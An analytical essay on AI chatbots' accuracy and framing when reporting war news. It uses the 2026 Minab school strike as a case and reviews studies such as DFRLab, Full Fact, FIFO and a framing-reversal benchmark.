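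On 6 March the Associated Press (2026) reported that several factors pointed to a US strike, including the US military's decision to open an assessment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. Human Rights Watch did not name an attacker.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. The newspaper had also verified a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the naval base beside the school. A summary that shortened this to "video shows a Tomahawk hitting the school" would make the evidence sound more direct than it was.

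The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) covered the same inquiry. Its headline omits the word "preliminary", which appears in the first sentence. That sentence also gives a toll of at least 175 and appears to attribute it to two US officials. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes a toll of more than 175 to Iranian officials. Anyone summarizing The Intercept's sentence could conclude that the US military had confirmed a figure that probably came from Iran.

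### What investigators had established by autumn

By 2 July the Associated Press was stating in its own voice that at least one US missile had hit the school. By then the monitoring group Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 children and 34 adults, and put the total at between 157 and 168. The higher figure had become a symbol. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and the country's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168".

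The US government still had not accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was nearing its end. In late June, President Donald Trump said "I don't think it was us" and that there had been "missiles flying all over the place".

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, one of them on the school. The two strikes together killed at least 178 civilians, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). A summary could easily give 178 as the toll at Minab alone. The experts also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to the Associated Press story of the same name. A summary that reported only one accusation would be accurate but give readers a lopsided view of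 the mission's work.

In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the internal report on the Minab school strike until after the midterm elections. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relayed the story and noted that the administration had still not admitted to the strike. Common Dreams also covered it in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Both headlines use the word "massacre". An assistant can cite Bloomberg's report of the planned delay without repeating that word.

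| Date | What a careful summary could have asserted |
|---|---|
| 28 February, first hours | Iranian state media reported that a strike had killed five students at a school in Minab. Nobody had independently confirmed this. |
| 1 March | A strike hit a school in Minab. A local prosecutor said 148 students had died. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and neither had accepted responsibility. |
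| 7 March | The evidence pointed to guided weapons and, according to the Associated Press, to a US strike. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, which Human Rights Watch could not verify. |
| 11 March | A preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to US officials. The Pentagon had not confirmed this publicly. |
| 2 July | At least one US missile hit the school. Airwars had named 157 dead, including 123 children. Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible. |
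| Mid-October | In addition, a UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its findings. |

The July entry is right to state US responsibility as fact, although President Trump doubted it, because verification depends on evidence, not on whether everyone involved agrees. His remark contained no evidence to counter the satellite images, the verified videos and the military's own preliminary finding. The remark is news and belongs in the summary, but writing in July that "Iran blames the United States, which denies it" would have hedged too much.

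Other claims about the same strike still need a source. A US official told the Associated Press anonymously that the people choosing targets had not known the building was a school. "The US mistakenly bombed a school" states that explanation as fact. "The US committed a war crime" is a stronger claim than there being "reasonable grounds to believe" it did. A single verification status for the whole event would hide these differences.

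Iranian state media outlet Press TV published *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* in November 2026. The headline correctly attributes the news of the lawsuits to Iran and treats the US attack as established. An assistant that put "alleged" before "US attack" because of the publisher would be judging the claim by who repeated it.

### Real photographs dismissed as old

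Soon after the strike, social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of illustrating it with a picture from a 2021 attack in Kabul. The picture was real and showed Minab, but Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that it was old. According to RTVE's fact-checkers, quoted in the EBU article, Grok repeated this "for hours" and "even called the media reports a hoax". It also accepted unsupported messages from disinformation accounts.

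A second photograph showed graves prepared for the victims. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok reportedly identified it as showing an unrelated disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers confirmed it was authentic. Satellite images analysed by Human Rights Watch also show workers preparing ground at Minab's cemetery on 1 March and rows of fresh graves there by 4 March.

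These answers over-hedge so much that they deny the event. That is worse than adding an unnecessary "reportedly", which doesn't deny that the event happened. A made-up place of origin looks like the result of a search, so it gives readers a reason to stop looking. It also implies that the outlet that published the picture deceived them.

DW found an earlier case of the same error, in which Grok said a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza was from Iraq in 2014. One likely cause is that people pass off old pictures as new in every war, so "this is old" is often the right answer, and a model can learn to give it without learning how to check it.

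In tests described below, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Chatbots from the same two companies had also rejected evidence of real graves. Training them only to be more trusting, or only to be more sceptical, would fix one of these errors but make the other more common.

Questions about some pictures also need a two-part answer. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which RTVE's fact-checkers traced to Google's AI tools. An assistant would be correct to call the image fake, but someone who asked about the strike and got only that answer might conclude that the strike was fake too. The assistant should add that the attack on the school is well documented.

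### How often Grok cited a fact-checker

Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, began verifying pictures from Minab within hours of the strike. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, by ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counts how often Grok mentioned the service in replies on X. Grok mentioned it 3 times on 27 February, 147 times the next day and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the count had reached 560, in 17 languages, and Minab dominated the replies.

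So Grok could find a specialist source within hours, including for users who don't read Persian. But the figures count citations and don't show whether the answers were correct. ASL19 studied only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so it missed any in which Grok wrongly called a picture old without citing a source. It also doesn't give the total number of replies about Minab, so the share that drew on a fact-check is unknown. ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material.

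ASL19's account of the strike shows why an assistant can't trust a fact-checker on every detail. ASL19 states that the missile killed 160 children and five staff members. Airwars had named 34 adults among the dead and put the total at no more than 168, so at most 134 of them could have been children. A faithful summary of ASL19 would repeat the figure of 160 children, so an assistant with both sources should give Airwars' count and attribute it.

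### Two larger collections of errors

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined the earlier war of June 2025. DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, found that Grok had published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. Researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 posts related to the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation and verification.

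The 130,000 posts show what people used Grok for, but the DFRLab did not grade them all for accuracy. Its best-known error rate comes from replies about a single AI-generated video that purported to show a ruined airport in Tel Aviv. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a community note, a correction that users write and rate, 31 per cent of the replies accepted the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure was 34 per cent when it included replies that accepted the damage but named another airport. Some replies contradicted each other within the same minute.

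Grok began citing the note about a minute after it appeared and used it as evidence 67 times. A few replies still called the video real. The improvement probably came mostly from the note, which gave Grok the answer, rather than from better image analysis.

In another case, Grok accepted a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv and cited reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as support. Those outlets had accurately reported real events in the war, and Grok inferred from their articles that an unrelated clip was authentic. The same error can occur in summaries, because an article can confirm that a city came under attack without confirming anything about the picture beside it.

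The DFRLab also found a case that Grok handled well. A post with more than four million views said the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify this. The same answer would have been right for the photograph of the graves until someone checked it.

Full Fact began its test in February 2026 and ran it alongside its normal work. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put the question to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, then asked it again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after.

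Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so those 39 errors can't be turned into a failure rate. One entry can cover several models, so 39 isn't a count of wrong answers either. About four in five of the errors concern a picture or a video. Most involve accepting something false, but Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and said so again after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.

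A published fact-check often helped. Every model that had been wrong about a fake photograph from a Ryanair flight corrected itself. In another case, Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but in the same answer denied that he was the mayor.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them.

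OpenAI's point about links is fair, since a model given only a link may never receive the picture. But it should then report that it had no image instead of identifying a street in Tel Aviv. Google's retest is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when published fact-checks could have supplied the answers. The retest shows that Gemini's website could get these claims right later, but not that it could have done so on the day.

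### Why another test went much better

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

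This is compatible with Full Fact's findings because the tasks were different. NPR and NewsGuard started from narratives they already knew to be false, and chatbots can often find a published rebuttal of such narratives. Full Fact deliberately asked its first round of questions before its own rebuttal existed. Grok's answers about the airport video improved once there was a correction to cite.

A chatbot can compare a written claim with news reports, but to identify a photograph it has to match buildings, signs and terrain, or find someone who has. The journalists who located the Minab school needed satellite images and help from colleagues at other broadcasters, and a chatbot that answers in seconds has probably done none of that work.

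The wording of a question can also affect a chatbot's answer. Full Fact kept its questions neutral, but on X, people usually tag Grok beneath a post that already makes a claim, and other users then argue with its answer. RTVE's account suggests that this pressure made the Minab error worse. Neither the DFRLab nor Full Fact reports asking the same model neutral and leading versions of the same question, so their results can't show how large the effect is.

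Web access can help or hurt a chatbot's answers, depending on what it finds. It gave Grok the community note and Factnameh's work, but also the messages from disinformation accounts. Turning search off would remove those messages, but the model would then have no information about a strike that happened after its training ended. A useful test would compare answers to the same questions on the same day with search on and off, but neither the DFRLab nor Full Fact reports one.

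Chance also affects whether a chatbot answers accurately. In *Stochastic Lies* (2024), Makhortykh and colleagues asked Perplexity and the forerunners of Gemini and Copilot about common Russian disinformation narratives on the war in Ukraine. Accuracy differed greatly between the products, and repeating a prompt could produce a substantially different answer. Google and Microsoft have since replaced those forerunners, but Grok showed the same instability a year later when it gave contradictory replies about the airport. A test that asks each question only once can therefore miss errors that other users will see.

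### Fact-checking tests and summaries

A fact-checking test measures whether an assistant's claims are true, not whether its summaries are faithful to their sources. An assistant might correctly reject the story about a misfired Iranian missile and still write "the strike killed 168 people" when summarizing an article that attributes the number only to Iranian state media.

The two tasks can require different answers. If a user now asks for a summary of the Human Rights Watch report of 7 March, a faithful assistant would write that the organisation had not determined who was responsible. An assistant that writes "Human Rights Watch found that the United States bombed the school" identifies the attacker correctly but misattributes the finding. A fact-checker would accept the claim about the attacker and might never check the attribution.

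These tests show what may happen when an assistant goes beyond a single article. Someone who asks "What happened in Minab?" expects it to choose sources, compare their dates and decide which claims to state as fact. The errors with photographs are direct evidence about how an assistant answers that kind of question, but much weaker evidence about how it would shorten one well-attributed article.

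Most of these tests are also biased toward false claims, which matters for training. Fact-checkers mainly investigate things they suspect are false, and NPR and NewsGuard deliberately chose false narratives. A chatbot that called every claim false would do very well on such material, but it would also have told the people who asked about Minab that the photographs of the school and the graves were fake. A fair test needs to include authentic pictures and confirmed events as well as falsehoods, and to penalize chatbots for rejecting what is real. Controlled tests of over-hedging in written summaries need the same balance and penalty.

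## Two tests of framing in machine-written news

A chatbot can get every fact about the Minab strike right and still favour one reading of it, for example by mentioning the naval base but not the wall separating the base from the school. A fact-checker would have no reason to mark such an answer wrong. Two research projects have tried to measure this slant in text that language models write. One counts how often news summaries contain framing. The other adds framing to articles and checks whether models can remove it.

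### How FIFO labels a summary

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) introduces FIFO, a benchmark containing 15,499 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. The summaries come from 27 systems, ranging from small models such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. The articles belong to XSum, a public dataset that pairs each BBC report with a one-sentence summary by a human writer. Cutting an article to one sentence forces a writer to choose what to stress, which makes XSum a good place to look for framing.

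FIFO labels each summary "Framed" or "Not Framed". In one example, the human summary, which counts as not framed, reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had turned up in South African burgers and sausages, and ended with "a study says". A system's summary of the same article described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals", which counts as framed because "scandal" adds a judgement.

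Labelling 15,499 summaries by hand would take too long, so three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) labelled each one, and the majority label was used. An expert in linguistics and framing analysis then labelled 320 of the machine-written summaries, consulting a second expert when unsure. The expert's labels agreed with the majority labels at a kappa of 0.616, which corresponds to the same label on roughly four summaries in five.

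That is respectable for such a subjective task. But it shows how well the jury matched one expert, not how well two experts working separately would match each other. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026), three researchers marked the biased words in a set of short news statements. Their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha. All three marked the same 119 words, and they had to discuss another 97 that only two of them had marked.

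### From flags to a rate

The jury makes mistakes, so Pastorino and Moosavi don't simply report the share of summaries it flagged. They used the 320 expert labels to find out what a flag is worth. When the jury said "Framed", the expert agreed 77.8 per cent of the time. When it said "Not Framed", the expert nevertheless found framing 16.3 per cent of the time. Each flagged summary therefore counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each unflagged one as 0.163. If F is the share of a system's summaries that the jury flagged, then

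rate = 0.778 × F + 0.163 × (1 − F)

Suppose a system writes 1,000 summaries and the jury flags 600. The flagged summaries contribute 0.778 × 600, or about 467, and the other 400 contribute 0.163 × 400, or about 65. The total is 532, so the system's framing rate is 53.2 per cent.

The formula simplifies to 0.163 + 0.615 × F. Since F is always between 0 and 1, every rate must lie between 16.3 and 77.8 per cent. A system whose summaries were all plain, and which the jury never flagged, would still score 16.3 per cent. The formula also shrinks differences between systems, so a ten-point gap in the jury's votes becomes a gap of about six.

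The shrinking goes wrong for systems that frame much more or much less than average, because the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common framing is. Suppose a jury catches 80 per cent of framed summaries and wrongly flags 18 per cent of the rest, which is compatible with FIFO's published agreement figures. If a system frames only 10 per cent of its summaries, the jury will flag 24.2 per cent of them (8 per cent correctly and 16.2 per cent by mistake), and FIFO's formula will convert that to an estimated framing rate of 31 per cent. For a system that frames 90 per cent of its summaries, the estimate would be 62 per cent.

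*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) avoids this with a correction from 1978 that uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of positive cases it catches) and specificity (the share of negative cases it passes). For framing, the correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the example, (0.242 − 0.18) ÷ 0.62 gives the true rate of 10 per cent.

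This correction and FIFO share a weakness, because both assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes about every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on exam questions with two judges and two models. On biology questions, one judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with the other model's. Applying the same correction to both models could even produce a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

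FIFO's formula treats every system alike, so it can't reverse a ranking like that or correct one that the jury got wrong. Pastorino and Moosavi mention small changes in rank after weighting, which the formula as they describe it could not cause. The human baseline is the weakest point, because all 320 expert labels are for machine-written summaries and nobody knows whether the jury judges human sentences equally well. Having the expert label a hundred human summaries too would have settled this.

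### What the rates showed

Larger models mostly framed more than the human writers did, and smaller ones often framed less. Pastorino and Moosavi don't conclude that the small models are neutral, because a garbled sentence may fail to express any frame. Within a family of models, however, the bigger versions tended to frame slightly less than the smaller ones, which suggests that training matters more than size.

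Framing rates also varied by topic. The rate for human summaries was about 53 per cent in political news and 31 per cent in health and science. Nearly all the most capable models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many exceeded it in health and science. Undoing the weighting shows that the jury flagged about 60 per cent of the human political summaries and 24 per cent of the health and science ones, so the gap between topics was larger than in the published rates.

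Pastorino and Moosavi chart the rates for "Conflicts and Crime", the category closest to war reporting, but don't state the figures. Even exact figures would be hard to apply to war reporting, because they sorted articles mainly by keywords such as "attack", "violence" and "crime", and the example they print for this category is a fire at a children's playground in Bristol.

Models fine-tuned on XSum framed less than the versions without that training. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is about 8 to 19 per cent. Training on XSum's BBC summaries presumably teaches a model to write like the BBC, with endings such as "a study says", and to pick up the BBC's habits in political news.

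All 27 systems, including GPT-2, date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates describe past systems rather than current ones. The finding about further training is more likely to last, because it comes from comparing models with and without that training.

Length may explain part of the gap between large models and people. Pastorino and Moosavi report that framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. Those numbers are puzzling for a dataset of one-sentence summaries, and the printed examples are only about 20 words long. But if the large models did write more, they had more chances to include a loaded phrase, and one is enough for the label "Framed". Comparing summaries of equal length would show how much of the gap remains.

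### One label for several faults

The system's summary in the South African example has three faults. The word "scandal" is framing, and dropping "a study says" is flattening. The summary also fails to report the news, because it reduces a finding about donkey and water buffalo to the absurd complaint that meat contains animals. The label "Framed" records only that something is wrong.

Other examples in the paper have the same problem. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, said her country's ties with the United States would continue whoever won the presidential election. One model wrote that she would "support the election of President Donald Trump". FIFO counts this as framed, but a reader would first object that she hadn't said it. Training that model to use calmer language would not correct the error.

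The label can also be hard to defend. During a lesson about refugees, a school told pupils that they would be taken away and might not see their parents again. The human summary gives the explanation only at the end ("in what later emerged as role play") and counts as not framed. Llama-2's version, "School apologizes for surprise lesson on refugees that caused anxiety in young students", counts as framed. The human summary is arguably more dramatic, because readers at first believe the threat is real.

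Differing definitions of bias add to the difficulty. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) builds a dataset around several definitions, each with paired examples. "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" is the neutral version and "Police crushed a mob after midnight" is the biased one. The second is clearly loaded, but whether the first is neutral depends on what the police did, because "dispersed" would understate a baton charge.

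More categories alone would not produce agreement. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026), ten people chose the main frame of ten news texts about migration from a list of 14, including "economic", "morality" and "security and defense". Their choices for each text were spread across three to six frames. For one text, nobody chose the label in the original dataset. Part of the disagreement comes from forcing people to name one frame for a passage of about 250 words, which has room for several.

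For an assistant that reports on a war, FIFO's biggest gap is that it doesn't trace a frame to its origin. In the method as described, the jury classifies a summary, but no step compares it with the article. A summary saying that the army had "punished" Talmera would get the same label whether the word came from the newspaper or the model. The assistant should attribute the word if it came from the newspaper, but use a different verb if the model introduced it.

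### Putting a frame in and asking for it back

Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, avoids the problem of origins by creating the frames. The test, published in September 2026, starts with 60 English news articles, each standardised to 180 to 260 words and paired with a list of 6 to 10 facts. A language model, GLM-5.2, then rewrote each article to favour or disfavour someone in it without changing the facts, and recorded every edit.

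There were three kinds of edit. Applied to Talmera, they might look like this:

| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | A missile hit the market | A missile ripped through the market |
| Who is the actor | The army has shelled Talmera since March | Talmera has come under shelling since March |
| Order of information | The death toll, then the army's explanation | The army's explanation, then the death toll |

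GLM-5.2 made three kinds of edit to 60 articles, each at three strengths, producing 540 altered versions. The 60 originals served as clean controls. Edits to loaded words involved two, four or six changes, and edits to the actor involved one, two or three. Edits to the order ranged from moving one item to reorganising the article and its opening.

Liu tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6, in two steps. Each model first read an article and reported any framing it found and its direction, after being told that there might be none. It then received the altered article and its own report, right or wrong, and had to write a faithful version with as little framing as possible. It never saw the original article, the list of facts or the record of edits.

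The main measure is the *reversal rate*, the share of recorded edits that the rewrite undoes. If GLM-5.2 changed four words and the rewrite undoes one change, the reversal rate is 0.25.

### Recognising a frame barely helped

The models correctly named both the kind and the direction of the framing in 297 of 1,575 cases (18.9 per cent). Even in those cases, the rewrites undid few of the recorded edits. They undid 75 of 1,052 (7.1 per cent), compared with 139 of 2,832 (4.9 per cent) in the other cases.

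The diagnosis may not have caused even those two points. Stronger edits were easier to recognise and to undo, so the correctly diagnosed articles probably contained more of them. Comparing articles with the same kind and strength of edit would separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the edit itself.

The models preserved the facts much better, with all three scoring 0.83 to 0.84. A program calculated these scores by matching words and numbers in the rewrite against the list of facts. A correct paraphrase can fail such a match, so the scores don't mean that the models lost 16 per cent of the facts. An inaccurate sentence can also pass, which is more worrying in war news. "The army fired at a command post" shares nearly all its words with "The army said it fired at a command post", so a word-matching score could miss the lost attribution.

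The results varied with the kind of edit. The recognition scores below are F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of edit | Measure | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | Recognition | 0.486 | 0.393 | 0.604 |
| | Reversal rate | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.041 |
| Who is the actor | Recognition | 0.000 | 0.163 | 0.419 |
| | Reversal rate | 0.061 | 0.078 | 0.091 |
| Order of information | Recognition | 0.290 | 0.187 | 0.308 |
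| | Reversal rate | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

All three models were best at recognising loaded words and worst at restoring the order of information. DeepSeek never correctly identified edits involving the actor, yet it undid 6.1 per cent of them, a higher share than for loaded words. Some edits evidently disappear by accident when a model rewrites a whole article, so a reversal rate of 5 or 6 per cent may include very little deliberate correction.

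The poor result for order matters for conflict reports. A model can recognize "ripped" as a loaded word, but when a report puts the army's explanation before the deaths, no single sentence is wrong. Entman's warning about "objective" reporting applies here too.

Stronger edits and longer reasoning had little effect on reversal rates. At the highest edit strength, the rates were still 0.059 to 0.085. Liu also turned on each model's built-in reasoning mode for the strongest edits, which raised DeepSeek's rate by 0.025, lowered Qwen's by 0.021 and left Kimi's unchanged.

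### False alarms on untouched articles

DeepSeek reported framing in 16.7 per cent of the clean articles, Qwen in 25.0 per cent and Kimi in 75.4 per cent. These figures need a comparison with the altered articles, because a model that never reports anything has no false alarms. Liu's scores allow a rough calculation of how often each model reported framing of any kind:

| Model | Altered articles flagged (calculated) | Clean articles flagged | Kind and direction both right | Reversal rate |
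|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 33% | 16.7% | 12.8% | 0.044 |
| Qwen | About 38% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 0.068 |
| Kimi | About 81% | 75.4% | 31.2% | 0.054 |

Kimi was the best of the three at naming the right kind of framing, but it flagged unaltered articles almost as often as altered ones. In a set split evenly between altered and unaltered articles, only about 52 per cent of Kimi's flags would be correct. For DeepSeek the figure would be about 66 per cent, but it would miss two in three altered articles.

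Models had trouble with this balance in an earlier test using Wikipedia edits. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave three models sentences that editors had removed for bias or written as neutral replacements. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of them biased, though only half were. Mistral-Medium called too few biased. GPT-4 favoured neither label but was right only about 60 per cent of the time. Giving the models Wikipedia's neutrality policy made no significant difference.

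These models are old, so their numbers should not be used to judge current models. But Liu's much newer models also differed widely in how much framing they detected.

### Does a failed reversal mean a failed rewrite?

A reversal rate near 5 per cent looks very poor beside other results. *AutoJourn* (2026) reports that its system for writing and editing news cut bias by 82 to 92 per cent. In the Wikipedia study, GPT-4's rewrites removed 79 per cent of the words that human editors had removed.

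The three numbers measure different things. *AutoJourn* runs a bias detector before and after rewriting and reports how far the detector's estimate falls. Most of its test sentences come from the same corpus of Wikipedia edits used to train its rewriting models, and the main fault in that corpus is wording. Deleting "ripped" would lower such a detector's estimate, but moving the death toll back to the top of an article might not change it.

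Liu's measure is stricter, and probably too strict. The models were told to reduce framing, not to recover an article they had never seen. For example, one edit changed "hit" to "ripped through". A rewrite that says "struck" removes the loaded word but doesn't restore the original. Liu told the models that they didn't need the exact original wording, but the paper gives no rule for deciding when an edit counts as reversed. If the rule depends on matching the original text, good rewrites will count as failures.

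A report can also be ordered fairly in more than one way. A rewrite could put the toll and the army's explanation in the same opening sentence, each with its source. This would leave the recorded edit partly in place, but the reader would still get both claims at once. Liu's conclusion lacks evidence from human readers, and it would be much stronger if they compared a few dozen rewrites with the altered articles and still found the slant.

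Readers' judgements can also mislead. In the Wikipedia study, people hired online rated the models' rewrites as more neutral than the editors' in 70 per cent of comparisons. Despite instructions to make minimal changes, the models added far more than the editors did and polished grammar and style. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this polish may have influenced the ratings. The same text could score low on Liu's test and still win readers' approval if fluent prose seems neutral regardless of the order in which it presents things.

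Because GLM-5.2 made every alteration, the test may measure how well three models handle the kind of slant GLM-5.2 produces rather than the kind found in newspapers. Liu reports that all 540 versions passed checks for factual accuracy and professional plausibility, but does not mention any human reader confirming that they felt slanted. Some edits may be too faint to harm anyone if left in. Repeating the test with alterations by a second model and by a few working editors would show whether the results hold for other slanted text. Testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which Liu did not include, would show whether they hold for other models.

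### Is there a neutral original?

The clean articles were real news, so they already contained framing. Suppose a newspaper writes that the army "punished" Talmera, and GLM-5.2, told to favour the army, changes this to "shelled". The altered version is more neutral, but a model would gain a point for restoring "punished" and lose it for leaving "shelled" alone. Kimi may also have been correct in some of its false alarms, where it reported framing that was already in the original articles.

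Liu describes the goal as recovery rather than neutrality, and a program can check recovery. Recovery is a good test of whether a model notices what changed between two versions, but it doesn't establish that the first version was fair.

Wikipedia's editing history suggests that contested subjects have no final neutral version. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite research that describes neutrality on Wikipedia as a process rather than an end result. Over three years, for example, editors rewrote the 39 facts in the article on "clean coal technology" 142 times.

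Some wordings are better than others. At least one US missile hit the school at Minab, and negotiation over wording should not turn that fact into a matter of perspective. Wikipedia's policy is that editors should avoid stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions, which covers both flattening and over-hedging. People who agree on the facts can still reasonably disagree about which to put first.

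### Rewrite the frame or point it out?

An assistant that finds slanted wording in a report can replace it silently or tell the reader about it. The best argument for rewriting is that readers respond to it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) showed opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster, to American conservatives. In the first experiment, a model swapped emotive words for milder ones, and the 176 participants trusted the new headlines no more than the originals. In the second, the model rephrased whole headlines, and conservatives found them more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the argument. Liberals did not react against the changes.

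The rewritten headlines show the problem with this trust. One original called a Trump order an "attack on the Civil Rights Act" and "a license to discriminate". The successful version described a "recent stance" that was "viewed as permitting discrimination". The model had turned the columnist's accusation into an opinion attributed to no one. In the next sentence, it changed the claim that the order makes discrimination easier to a claim that the order "could permit" discrimination.

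Other conservative readers compared the original headlines with the rewrites. They thought a factual claim had changed in 24.0 per cent of judgements for the word swaps and 38.1 per cent for the deeper rewrites, although the instructions for both had forbidden changing any facts. The same technique applied to Minab would produce "a strike viewed as having killed children", which is calmer but less accurate than "a strike that killed children".

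Models also predict poorly whether their rewriting works. Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models simulate the conservative participants, and all six predicted that the word swaps would raise trust. The swaps did not raise trust among the actual participants, so a developer who tested a rewriting tool on simulated readers would have wrongly approved it.

*Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues, 2024) reports that news professionals found similar side effects when chatbots' edits were checked against a list of editors' concerns. Some models, including ChatGPT, made unnecessary changes that could alter an author's style and create misinformation. The models were also worse than experts at judging the edited texts.

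Another objection is that the wording belongs to the journalist. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) proposes a summarization method that keeps the morally charged words journalists choose or quote, on the grounds that they carry judgements about people and events. The method goes too far if the summary repeats those words as its own. But a summary that removes a newspaper's opinion of a war badly serves readers who want to know that opinion.

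Pointing out the frame answers that objection because it keeps the word and shows who used it. An assistant could write: "The army has shelled Talmera since March. The newspaper calls this punishment but gives no evidence of the army's motive." The reader learns the fact, the newspaper's interpretation and the reason for caution. The reader can also see if the assistant has judged the wording unfairly, which a silent rewrite would hide by removing the original.

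Hinterreiter's experiment offers some evidence that visual aids can teach readers to spot biased words. First, 214 Americans read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one of six visual aids or none. They then looked for biased words in six statements about abortion, without any aid. People who had seen no aid found 25 per cent of the words that the researchers had marked as biased. Those who had seen biased words highlighted found 37 per cent, and a slightly larger share of their picks was correct. Those who had seen a gauge rating each statement's bias as low, medium or high found 38 per cent.

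Neither a plain bar showing the same quantity as the gauge nor a label for the outlet's politics had a reliable effect. General warnings like the red notice on Apple's news summaries seem to teach readers little. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the exact gains are uncertain. The highlights came from human experts, and *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) found automated labels less accurate and less effective than human ones, though still somewhat useful.

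The most obvious danger of flagging is false alarms. An assistant as suspicious as Kimi would flag three in four untouched articles, and readers would either ignore the warnings or come to distrust everything, which in war reporting is a form of over-hedging. Hinterreiter found that people who thought a statement was emotional also tended to think it was biased, with a correlation of 0.71. The sentence "The strike killed 123 children" is bound to upset readers, and flagging it would encourage them to doubt a count that investigators made name by name.

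A model's explanation can also persuade people when it shouldn't. The ten annotators in the migration study rated a small Llama model's reasons for its choice of frame at about 4 out of 5, on average, for making sense. Yet the same model had matched the dataset's label for only 36 per cent of articles in a balanced set of 700. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues see this partly as a strength, since a good argument for another frame can make a reader think again. But an assistant that millions of people consult would push them all towards the same alternative frame.

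The case for flagging is therefore strongest when the flag is narrow. The assistant should quote the word, attribute it to whoever used it, and identify what the article leaves unsupported, all of which a reader can check. If the assistant instead writes "This article is biased against the army," the reader has to trust its verdict, and the false alarm rates give little reason to do so. The assistant should be just as specific about order and omission, for instance "The article gives the army's explanation in its first sentence and the death toll in its ninth."

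Flags can't replace careful writing, because an assistant has to choose words for its own summary before it can comment on anyone else's. A one-line notification has no room to say who used a word such as "punished", so it's better to leave the word out.

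## Keeping source and certainty when text is shortened

A short summary of the Talmera report can leave out the verb "punished" without misleading anyone. If it leaves out "the health ministry said", the ministry's claim reads as an established fact. When a program has to shorten the text, cutting either one saves about the same amount of space.

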